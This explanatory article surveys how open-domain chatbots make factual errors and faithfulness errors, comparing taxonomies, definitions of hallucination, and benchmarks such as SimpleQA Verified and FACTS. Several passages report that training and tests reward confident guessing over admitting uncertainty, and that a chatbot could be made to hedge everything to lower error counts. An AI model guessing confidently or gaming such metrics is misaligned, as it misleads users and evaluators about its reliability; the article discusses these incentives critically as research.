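# Factual errors and faithfulness errors in open-domain chatbots, and which matter more

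## How chatbots produce answers and why two kinds of error are counted

An open-domain chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is meant to talk about any subject, from small talk to factual questions. Researchers count two kinds of error in its replies. A factual error is a false claim about the world. A faithfulness error is a misreport of a text the chatbot was given or fetched, such as a user's contract or a web page. The everyday word "hallucination" covers both, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) still defines it broadly enough to include both false content and content with no reliable basis. Researchers separate the two kinds of error because of how a chatbot produces a reply.

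### From training text to reply

Every such chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) call models of this type the established paradigm and list GPT-5, Claude 4 and the Gemini series among them.

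The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. A network that reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has in effect stored that fact, though nobody entered it directly. Information that a model can produce from its training alone is called parametric knowledge.

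That store has gaps, and they are not apparent from the chatbot's answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A network can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any given person.

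Their explanation is partly a proof. Suppose one uses the model as a classifier, which passes a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tests it on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. Then, roughly,

error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier.

Where valid statements and errors look alike, the classifier does badly, so the model must produce errors. As a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds even when the training text contains no mistakes, but it assumes that the model's probabilities fit that text reasonably well. It would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know" to every question.

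A chatbot's reply depends on both the model's parameters and the text the model can read while answering, which includes the user's message, the earlier conversation and any attached files. In retrieval, software turns the question into a search, fetches documents or web pages, and adds passages from them to this text as a source. *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge*, a 2023 survey, describes a search tool used by Google's chatbot LaMDA that takes in "How old is Rafael Nadal?" and returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". One part of LaMDA drafted a reply, and another queried the tool, repeatedly if necessary, before settling on the final wording.

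The method gets its usual name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which also demonstrated its main advantage, that developers can replace the searchable store with a newer one without changing the model. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) lists extra storage and extra computation at answering time among retrieval's drawbacks, so there is a reason to let a chatbot answer some questions from its parameters even when it has a search tool. When it does search, the model still draws on its training as well as the fetched page, and a reader cannot tell which words came from which source unless the reply includes accurate citations.

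A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The standard remedy is to train it on human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write good replies and trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each reply a score r. If people preferred reply A to reply B, training increases σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Third, the chatbot generated replies to new prompts, and training adjusted its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

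The ratings helped with both kinds of error. On tasks where the reply should contain only information from the supplied text, made-up content fell from 41% to 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about the world, the new models gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But the reward model doesn't check facts. It predicts what raters will like, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests also favor confident answers, because most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

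Chatbots tend to give wrong answers without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but tone is still far too weak a signal for a reader to sort good answers from bad.

### One question answered twice

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on the news. One question was "Who is the Pope?", asked in 2025 shortly after Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster "Francis" (RNZ, 2025). A chatbot can produce an answer like that in either of two ways.

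When the chatbot answers from memory, it runs no search, and the model is given only the question. Its training text ends before the succession and contains twelve years of articles in which the Pope is Francis, so the model gives "Francis" a high probability and the reply is wrong. In the birthday case, the training text held too little for the model to learn the fact, whereas here the model learned a fact that later went out of date. Either way, the result is a factual error and not a faithfulness error, because the model had no source to misreport.

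When a chatbot uses retrieval, it searches, receives a page and writes its answer from that page, so errors can occur at more points.

The search may return the wrong page. If it returns an article from 2024, a model that reports the article accurately will still answer "Francis". A similar error occurred in the same study when Copilot, answering a question about bird flu, said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gizmodo reported that Copilot's source was a BBC article from 2006. A recent page can also be unsuitable. When Radio France asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, Gemini repeated a comedian's joke from a satirical column as though it were news.

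Even when the search works, the model can misreport the page it finds. An up-to-date article on Leo XIV will very likely mention Francis too, and the model may attach Francis's dates to Leo. It may also add a detail from its parameters, say about Leo's earlier career, and present it as part of the article. Even if that detail is true, it misleads a user who relies on the reply to know what the article contains. In the worst case, the page gives the new pope's name but the model answers with the old one from its parameters, so the reply is both false and unfaithful to the page.

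Retrieval therefore gives a chatbot information newer than its training data, but the chatbot can then misrepresent the text it retrieves, an error that is impossible when it answers from memory alone. The accuracy of its answer also depends partly on the accuracy of the retrieved page.

### From small talk to assistants

Much of the older research on open-domain chatbots did not use such a page. In January 2020, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Their paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), defined open-domain chatbots as systems that can converse on any topic. They paid crowd workers to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Factual accuracy was judged only as part of the first question, as workers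 were told to use common sense and mark a reply as not making sense if anything seemed off, including factual mistakes. The team added the second question because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on making sense.

Facebook's BlenderBot followed within months. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) compared chatbots on how engaging and human they seemed, and their own beat Meena on engagingness by 75% to 25%. They already warned that such models "hallucinate knowledge", and built a variant that could pick a sentence from Wikipedia before replying, with a classifier deciding at each turn whether it needed one.

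LaMDA, in 2022, was closer to today's systems. Besides the quality of the chat, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, measured groundedness: of the replies that make claims about the outside world, the share that authoritative sources support. They wrote that grounding does not guarantee accuracy, but lets a user judge a reply by how reliable its source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it. This already applies both standards, factual accuracy to the source and faithfulness to the reply.

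Researchers' terms changed more slowly than the chatbots themselves. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) still described open-domain dialogue as long conversation that engages users, and thought some made-up content might be acceptable there. They also considered it almost impossible to check facts in such chat, because the systems usually had no connection to outside sources. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, and later assistants search the web, read uploaded files and answer medical questions in the same window where people chat about films. The term "open-domain chatbot" fits these assistants at least as well as it fitted Meena, but a finding from 2020 about what people want from such a chatbot may not apply to them.

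### Where the two standards came from

The practice of judging a text against its source developed in research on automatic summarization. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) already described the problem of "fake summaries" that depart from the sentence they condense. This standard suits summarization because people read a summary in place of a document, so they need to know what the document contains. Whoever checks the summary also has the document at hand and doesn't need to research facts beyond it.

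Even in summarization, the standard is hard to apply when a summary adds a true detail that its source lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One system, summarizing a report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, wrote of "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct but did not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true, though they noted that the field had reached no consensus. There was reason for caution, since more than 90% of the additions from outside the articles in their data were wrong. The systems they studied were far weaker than current ones.

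Research on question answering started with factual errors. A person who asks for a birthday supplies no document for the answer to be faithful to, so the evaluator needs a list of correct answers. Ji and colleagues describe the source in this line of work as world knowledge.

A general chatbot does both jobs, often in one conversation, so its developers adopted both measures. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives separate results for "closed-domain" hallucinations, where the model adds to a text it was told to stick to, and "open-domain" hallucinations, where it makes false claims about the world without reference to any text. ("Open-domain" has a different meaning in "open-domain chatbot".) GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

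OpenAI had GPT-4 itself do some of the grading for that comparison, an early use of what researchers now call a model judge. A model judge is a language model that grades a reply by checking it against something else, such as a document or a list of correct facts. This costs far less than human graders but adds a second source of error. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared its judge with human raters on answers to questions about images. The judge caught 78% of the contradictions that the raters had marked, and 63% of the contradictions it flagged matched one marked by a rater.

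A Google benchmark separately tests how well models answer from memory, search the web, work from a supplied document and answer questions about images. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on questions from memory rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, while accuracy on supplied documents fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. The overall score, a plain average of the four tests, rose, so it doesn't show that decline. Whether the newer model is more reliable depends on which of the two kinds of error matters more to the user, and the average assumes they matter equally.

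Researchers who test and improve chatbots that talk about any topic can put either factual errors or faithfulness errors first. Which they should choose depends on how often each kind occurs, how often users catch it, and how much harm it does when they don't.

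## What counts as a factual error and what as a faithfulness error

A factual error is a mismatch between a claim and the world, and a faithfulness error is a mismatch between a claim and a source. A source is any text in the chatbot's input when it answers, such as an uploaded document, a fetched page or the earlier conversation. Most replies make several claims, some right and some wrong, so evaluators often divide a reply into atomic claims, the smallest pieces they can check separately. For example, "The museum opened in 1962 in a former brewery" contains two atomic claims, one about the year and one about the building.

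The definitions are:

- A factual error is a claim that conflicts with how the world is, whatever the source contains.
- A faithfulness error is a claim that the reply presents as resting on the source, although the source contradicts it or does not support it.

A source supports a claim if it entails the claim, meaning the claim must be true if the source is. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from the document as faithfulness errors, so a chatbot may turn "opened in 1962" into "dates from the 1960s".

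Whether a claim counts as a faithfulness error also depends on whether the chatbot presents it as based on a source. A citation or a phrase like "according to the page" presents a claim this way. Every claim in a summary is also presented this way, as is every claim in a reply when the user has written "answer only from this page". A chatbot that writes "The page gives 1962, but the museum actually opened in 1952" disagrees with the page but commits neither error, because it reports the page correctly and adds a true claim of its own.

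### One museum, four claims

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a page about a museum and asks for a short history based on it. The museum opened in 1952, but the page misprints the year as 1962. It correctly describes the building as a former brewery. The table sorts four claims the chatbot might make, all attributed to the page.

| | The page supports the claim | The page does not support the claim |
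|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | "The building used to be a brewery": no error | "The museum opened in 1952": faithfulness error |
| The claim is false | "The museum opened in 1962": factual error | "The museum opened in 1972": both errors |

A checker who compares the three years only with the page will accept 1962 and reject 1952, while one who looks them up in the city archive will accept 1952 and reject 1962. Both will reject 1972, which matches neither the page nor the archive.

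The answer 1952 gives the user the right year, so it is harmless if the user wanted to know about the museum. If the user is the page's editor and wanted to know what was on it, the chatbot has hidden the misprint. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries annotated by experts, gives a similar example in which a passage claims that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is a hallucination, even though the statement is true.

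The two checks give different results here only because the page is wrong about the year. If a page is accurate, everything it supports is true and everything it contradicts is false, so the results can differ only for claims that the page neither supports nor contradicts. The distinction therefore matters most when sources are mistaken, out of date or incomplete, as they often are on the open web.

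### Four classifications and what they leave out

The oldest common division, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, comes from research on summarization. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the source document and extrinsic if it added material that wasn't there. One of their systems renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", and they labeled "Nigel" extrinsic because the article did not contain the name.

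Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them by a claim's logical relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. In their example, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, which they label intrinsic. Under the older rule, a year that appears nowhere in the source would be extrinsic. The label for the museum answer, 1972, therefore depends on which paper an evaluator follows.

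Neither version depends on whether an answer is true. The false answer 1962 gets no label because the page supports it. The answers 1952 and 1972 get the same label, although one of them is right.

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued that a division designed for summaries no longer fitted chatbots, because chatbots are open-ended and their hallucinations are mostly factual. Their first category, factuality hallucination, covers claims that contradict known facts (Thomas Edison invented the telephone) and claims that nobody can verify (the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger"). Their second, faithfulness hallucination, covers departures from a supplied text, as well as ignored instructions and faulty logic, such as solving 2x = 8 and getting x = 3.

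This is close to the pair of definitions above, with two differences. Huang and colleagues present the categories as alternatives, so a claim like 1972, which belongs in both, has no obvious place. Their faithfulness category also combines different kinds of error. A model that gets an equation wrong has not misreported any document, and a developer who sees a high "faithfulness" error rate can't tell from it whether to improve the model's reading, instruction-following or arithmetic.

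*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides faithfulness errors into two types. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a user writes about a friend called Hill and the summary calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination departs from the model's own earlier output, as when a reply introduces Adam Silver as head of the NBA, the American basketball league, and then calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor. Huang and colleagues use "context" differently, to mean the text the user supplied. The paper's third type, the fact-conflicting hallucination, contradicts world knowledge or cannot be verified against it.

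The word "conflicting" fits additions badly, because a detail that the source lacks may not conflict with anything. Zhang and colleagues count such details anyway. They gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to. It named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention, and they called this error input-conflicting. They also still group instructions and documents together as "input". Their survey concentrates on fact-conflicting errors, as they say most recent research does. They suggest this is because such errors are harder to check without an agreed authority and have more side effects in practical use. The second reason is a claim about harm, which a classification can't establish.

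*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) departs furthest from the others. It calls an output a hallucination only if the output is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and it treats truth as a separate matter, called factuality. Suppose a model's training ended in September 2023, and a year later a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo, 2021" is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but by this definition it is not a hallucination, because it matches everything the model learned. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

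They have two arguments for drawing the line there. First, judging truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may dispute that authority, whereas the training data and the input are at least fixed texts. Second, the problems have different remedies. Training a model to decline when unsure makes it invent less but teaches it no new facts, while retrieval can give it the new fact about Paris.

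The second argument is good, and it also holds for the Pope Francis example, because caution about unfamiliar names would not have helped a model whose training text was full of Francis. The first is weaker in practice. Developers rarely publish their training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in. They also accept a claim if any part of the training data supports it. Text drawn from the web contains plenty of myths, so by this standard a model that repeats one would be wrong without hallucinating, though the reader would see a false statement either way.

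Defining a hallucination as a claim that the training data doesn't support suits research on what models learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses this definition to study training methods that limit how much a model can retain about any one record. Under it, a true claim that appears elsewhere in the training data is acceptable even if the article under evaluation lacks it. In a summary of that article, the same claim would be an error.

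The next table applies the four schemes to the museum example. The last row adds a case in which the model was given no page, but its training text contained the same misprint.

| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, from the page | No hallucination | Factuality | Fact-conflicting | Factuality problem, no hallucination |
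| 1952, credited to the page | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | Intrinsic |
| 1972, credited to the page | Intrinsic | Fits both categories | Input- and fact-conflicting | Intrinsic, plus a factuality problem |
| 1962, from memory | Intrinsic, if world knowledge serves as the source | Factuality | Fact-conflicting | Factuality problem, no hallucination |

The meaning of "extrinsic" varies more than that of any other term. For Ji and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination may well be true. Bao and colleagues require that it be neither supported by the passage nor factual. For Bang and colleagues, it conflicts with the training data. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term for any claim that is false about the real world. A developer who announces that extrinsic hallucinations have fallen by half could mean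 any of these. The meaning of "factuality" varies too. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, notes that some benchmarks use it for truth and others for agreement with the retrieved text.

### Hard cases

The most disputed case is an addition that is true but missing from the source. In Tay's example, a system retrieves a passage that gives the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date but not its location, and answers that the tower is in Paris. Bao and colleagues would call this "benign", their label for a clear hallucination that is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic and that a reader would accept or welcome. RAGTruth, a collection of annotated answers that Tay discusses, marks such additions as hallucinations but tags them separately as possibly true.

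Under the definition above, a true addition is a faithfulness error whenever the reply presents it as part of the source, because a reader who relies on the source to check the answer can't tell a true addition from a false one without looking elsewhere. Making an exception for welcome additions would also make the count depend on each annotator's taste, and the annotators of *FaithBench* agreed poorly on which additions were benign. The factual check still records that the addition was true. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, a set of models for detecting hallucinations, reach a similar result by distinguishing between tasks. They count unsupported information as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the supplied text, and not in tasks that ask for new information.

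It is harder to say when an inference from a source becomes an addition to it. Tay gave NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents, a text saying that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and asked whether he was born after 2 January 1959. NotebookLM failed to infer that he was not, but GPT-4o succeeded. Any sensible definition of support would allow this inference. In another of Tay's tests, GPT-4o and several academic search tools inferred too much. They were given the abstract of a study that measured how many gender-related concepts appeared in papers, and they concluded that a certain search method would retrieve more papers by male authors.

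A workable rule is that the chatbot may use general knowledge, such as that people are born before they take office, but not additional specific facts about the subject, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands. Some cases remain unclear, because a step that is obvious to a cardiologist may be new information to a patient.

An answer that was right when training ended is a factual error if the world has since changed. "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo" was true in September 2023, but it is an error if the user asks a year later. Even without newer information, the chatbot can avoid the error by adding "as of September 2023", because the dated claim is still true. The outdated answer is not a faithfulness error unless the chatbot also misreported a source.

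Real citations on unsupported claims are the clearest faithfulness errors outside summaries. If a chatbot writes "The museum opened in 1972" and links to a page that gives 1962, it presents the page as support for a claim the page contradicts. This is a faithfulness error even if the page is reputable and about the right museum. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines the property such a reply lacks, under the name "Attributable to Identified Sources". The definition first covers sentences that make sense alone, then extends to those whose meaning depends on context. The extension is necessary because a sentence like "It opened in 1962" can't be checked against a source until one knows what "it" is.

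Two similar cases are factual errors. If the cited work does not exist, there is no text to misreport, and the false claim is that the work exists. If the chatbot cites a real article from memory, without having fetched it, a false statement about the article's contents is also a factual error, because the chatbot had no source text to be faithful to. Readers can rarely tell whether the chatbot fetched the article, but developers can, and the two kinds of error need different remedies.

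Self-contradiction doesn't need its own category. If one reply says the museum opened in both 1962 and 1972, at least one year is wrong, so the reply contains at least one factual error. If it attributes both years to a page that is itself consistent, it also contains at least one faithfulness error. A reader can tell from the contradiction that there is an error without looking anything up, but can't tell which claim is wrong. Across turns, the earlier conversation counts as a source, so "as I mentioned, it opened in 1972" is a faithfulness error if the chatbot had written 1962. Changing an answer is not in itself a faithfulness error, since otherwise every correction would be one.

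Ignoring an instruction is neither a factual error nor a faithfulness error. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and receives "The capital of France is Paris." The reply is useless, but it is true and misreports nothing. Counting it as unfaithful would confuse following instructions with reporting texts accurately. Omissions are also neither kind of error, though Xu and colleagues list them under faithfulness. A summary that leaves out the museum's closure can mislead badly, but it contains no unsupported claim, so evaluators need a separate measure of completeness to catch it.

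Casual chat is full of opinions, as in an example from Ji and colleagues. One speaker asks which tennis player the other likes best, and the background text describes four leading players. Ji and colleagues label the reply "I like Roger Nadal the most!" intrinsic because it fuses Roger Federer with Rafael Nadal. A second reply picks Djokovic and adds that he has ranked among the world's ten best singles players, and they label it extrinsic. The second reply is easier to judge when divided into atomic claims. The preference makes no claim about tennis that could be true or false, and no text needs to support it. The ranking is a true factual claim, and would be a faithfulness error only if the chatbot had credited it to the background text. Misreporting someone else's opinion, however, is a faithfulness error, as when a review panned a museum and the chatbot writes that the reviewer loved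 it.

Zhang and colleagues treat all statements that nobody can verify as fact-conflicting to keep the rule clear, though they concede that some, such as an idea for a research paper, are perfectly acceptable. Under the definition above, a factual error must conflict with the world, so an evaluator should report a claim that nobody can check as undecided. Sometimes, though, a lack of evidence shows that a claim is false. The "Parisian tiger" is false because a tiger native to Paris would have left records. An invented remark by the museum's founder at a private dinner would leave no trace either way, but an evaluator can still check whether the chatbot reported its source faithfully. If the chatbot credits the remark to a page that doesn't contain it, that is a faithfulness error whether or not the founder ever said it.

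### Hallucination as confident error

Two recent proposals would replace these categories with a single definition of hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification. If the date is wrong, "The museum opened in 1972" would be a hallucination, and "I think it opened in 1972, but I'm not sure" would not.

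Their argument starts from a trade-off. A model's internal confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones only imperfectly, so a model that stays silent when unsure also withholds many correct answers. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence signal was about as informative as those in the literature. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. If the model may hedge instead, users get the uncertain answers along with a warning. The authors compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a guess. They ask for what they call faithful uncertainty, in which the wording of each answer matches the model's internal confidence. ("Faithful" here refers to the model's own state and has nothing to do with a source.)

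Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reach the same definition from a review of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, drawn from five major conferences. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work.

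Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors by rewording the question. If the model answers some rewording correctly, it had the knowledge but failed to apply it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly, they call the error a confabulation. Methods that estimate uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and under 4% of the confabulations. This difference is a good reason not to combine the two in a single error rate. The experiments tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions answered from memory.

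One objection to this definition is that hedging a false claim does not make it true. A user who reads that the museum "probably" opened in 1972 may still write 1972 in a school essay. In *Wrong with Confidence*, about a quarter of wrong answers contained some hedge, so the new definition could cut the error count by up to a quarter without the chatbot getting any more answers right. A developer could cut it further by making the chatbot hedge everything. Yona and colleagues recognize this danger and respond that uniform hedging gives users no information, so they want each hedge to match the model's confidence in that answer.

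Kim and colleagues' labeling rule can hide confident errors because they label whole questions rather than individual replies. If the model never answers a question correctly but expresses uncertainty under at least one of the test wordings, they label the question as expressed uncertainty, even if the reply to the original wording was confidently wrong. When they added an instruction inviting the model to admit ignorance, the share of failed questions labeled as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. Some of that drop could come from questions that the model still answered with full confidence without the invitation, which most users don't give.

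The confidence signal may also be too unreliable to base the definition on. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on four datasets, covering both unfaithful answers and answers from memory. The link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Their models were small and dated (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2), so newer ones may do better. Yona and colleagues could reply that a hedge only has to match the model's internal state, not the truth. But errors the model makes with full internal confidence, probably including the outdated pope, would then remain. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

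The proposal does not yet help much with faithfulness errors, because Yona and colleagues exclude contradictions of a source text. It is better to treat confidence as a further property of a claim, which an evaluator can record alongside the claim's truth and support. A chatbot can misreport a contract with or without hedging, just as it can when it gives a wrong birthday.

### Hallucination as contradiction of a stated world

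*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) proposes one formula meant to cover all the older definitions. In its opening example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two researchers disagree about which world the answer should describe.

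They therefore ask every evaluator to specify three things in advance. The reference world W is whatever fixes the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. The view is the part of W that the model can see. The conflict policy P decides which authority wins when two disagree. Together these give a function that assigns each claim c in the reply to input x one of three values:

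T(x, c) = true, false or unknown.

The reply contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. If W is the page, the museum answer 1962 is true and 1952 is false. If W is the real world, 1952 is true and 1962 is false. Factual and faithfulness errors therefore differ only in the reference world, and a model can improve on one and get worse on the other, as Gemini did on Google's benchmark.

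The formula works best in artificial worlds. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simple grid-based games, chess and computer terminals, where software can compute the truth of every claim without a human or model judge. In some grid levels a notice board contradicts what the model has observed, and the stated policy is to trust observation. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 5.0% of the grid questions overall, but to 0.4% of those about what was directly visible and 25.3% of those about what an action would cause.

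Liu and colleagues also respond to the confidence proposal, arguing that better hedging can suppress hallucinations without fixing their cause. For example, a web-browsing model that fails to notice a "Submit" button may honestly express doubt about how to proceed. It has made no false claim, but its understanding of the page is still wrong and it still fails the task.

An open-domain chatbot has no such built world. Liu and colleagues concede this and suggest substituting a bounded, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Evaluators would then measure consistency with that reference rather than absolute truth. This is an honest approach, and most tests already take it without saying so. But if the reference is wrong, an evaluator will mark a true answer that contradicts it as a hallucination.

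The formula also has a gap. Suppose the page is W and the chatbot adds that an architect named Holm designed the museum. The page doesn't mention an architect, so the value is "unknown" and the formula doesn't count the reply as a hallucination. The formula therefore exempts the additions that Ji and colleagues called extrinsic, which made up most of the hallucinations Maynez and colleagues found. An evaluator can close the gap by treating "unknown" as an error when the reply attributes the claim to the page, but that rule is the second half of the definition of a faithfulness error.

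The conflict policy causes a different problem, because it hides one of the two kinds of error. If the evaluator always follows the page, 1962 is marked correct even though the user has been given the wrong year. If the evaluator follows the real world instead, 1952 is marked correct even though the chatbot misreported the page. An evaluator who wants to detect both errors has to check the answer twice, once against the page and once against the real world.

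## How factual errors are measured

Checking an answer for factual errors requires knowing what is true. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) simplify this by using questions with one short answer, which is looked up beforehand. The short-answer tests below are also run without search tools or documents, so they measure parametric knowledge and detect only factual errors.

### Choosing questions and fixing answers

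OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in late 2024. A typical one asks which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the set was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers, and surplus questions of over-represented types. This left 1,218 questions, which they then cut to 1,000.

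Flaws in the test lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on those 1,218 questions by more than four points. The model first scored 54.0. After Haas and colleagues corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, the same model scored 56.5. Its score reached 58.4 when they also replaced exact figures with acceptable ranges, so that an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers would pass where the key gave 8,282.

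Cheng and colleagues built FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's benchmark that tests memory, from facts many people look up, such as a rapper's hometown or the boiling point of triphosgene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, drafted an answer to each question, and the team kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported the draft. Wikipedia is in nearly every model's training data, so a model that fails a question was probably trained on the fact but did not retain it. Three human checkers then verified each answer on the open web. The test has 2,104 questions, half of which are kept secret so that developers can't train on them.

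Human checking is slow, and in *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, largely automated the process. Their program, built on GPT-5, read authoritative publications, wrote questions on 42 topics from law to software, and revised or deleted the bad ones. For instance, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so the program changed it to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program can produce thousands of questions and update them cheaply, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing might favor other GPT models.

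All three teams deliberately made their tests hard, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all failed. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. At the end they discarded 73 questions that the leading models all got right, which brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's score back down to 55.6.

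A test that keeps only the questions other models fail overstates how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, and the test keeps the 100 that other models fail. A model that gets 60 of those wrong, and 9 of the remaining 900, has an error rate of 60% on the test and 6.9% across all 1,000 questions. The real proportions are unknown.

The filter can also favor some models over others. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, as one would expect, since the questions were picked because it had failed them. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the filter models, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a predecessor in the filter, but it scored half a point higher. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering with models that their leaderboard does not rank.

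None of these tests covers disputed facts. Cheng and colleagues told their checkers to mark an answer inaccurate if sources disagreed about it, and then revised or discarded the question. Haas and colleagues removed questions with more than one defensible answer. Otherwise, a model could be marked wrong for giving an answer that another source supports. But people ask chatbots about casualty figures and who invented things, and a model could present one side of every such dispute as settled without losing points on these tests.

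### Grading each reply

A model judge compares each reply with the answer key. SimpleQA grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues' instructions to the judge use the example of a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that gives Malia and Sasha but expresses uncertainty counts as correct. A tentative guess at a wrong name counts as incorrect, although it wouldn't count as a hallucination if the term covered only confident errors. A reply that offers several possible pairs without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn points by listing guesses.

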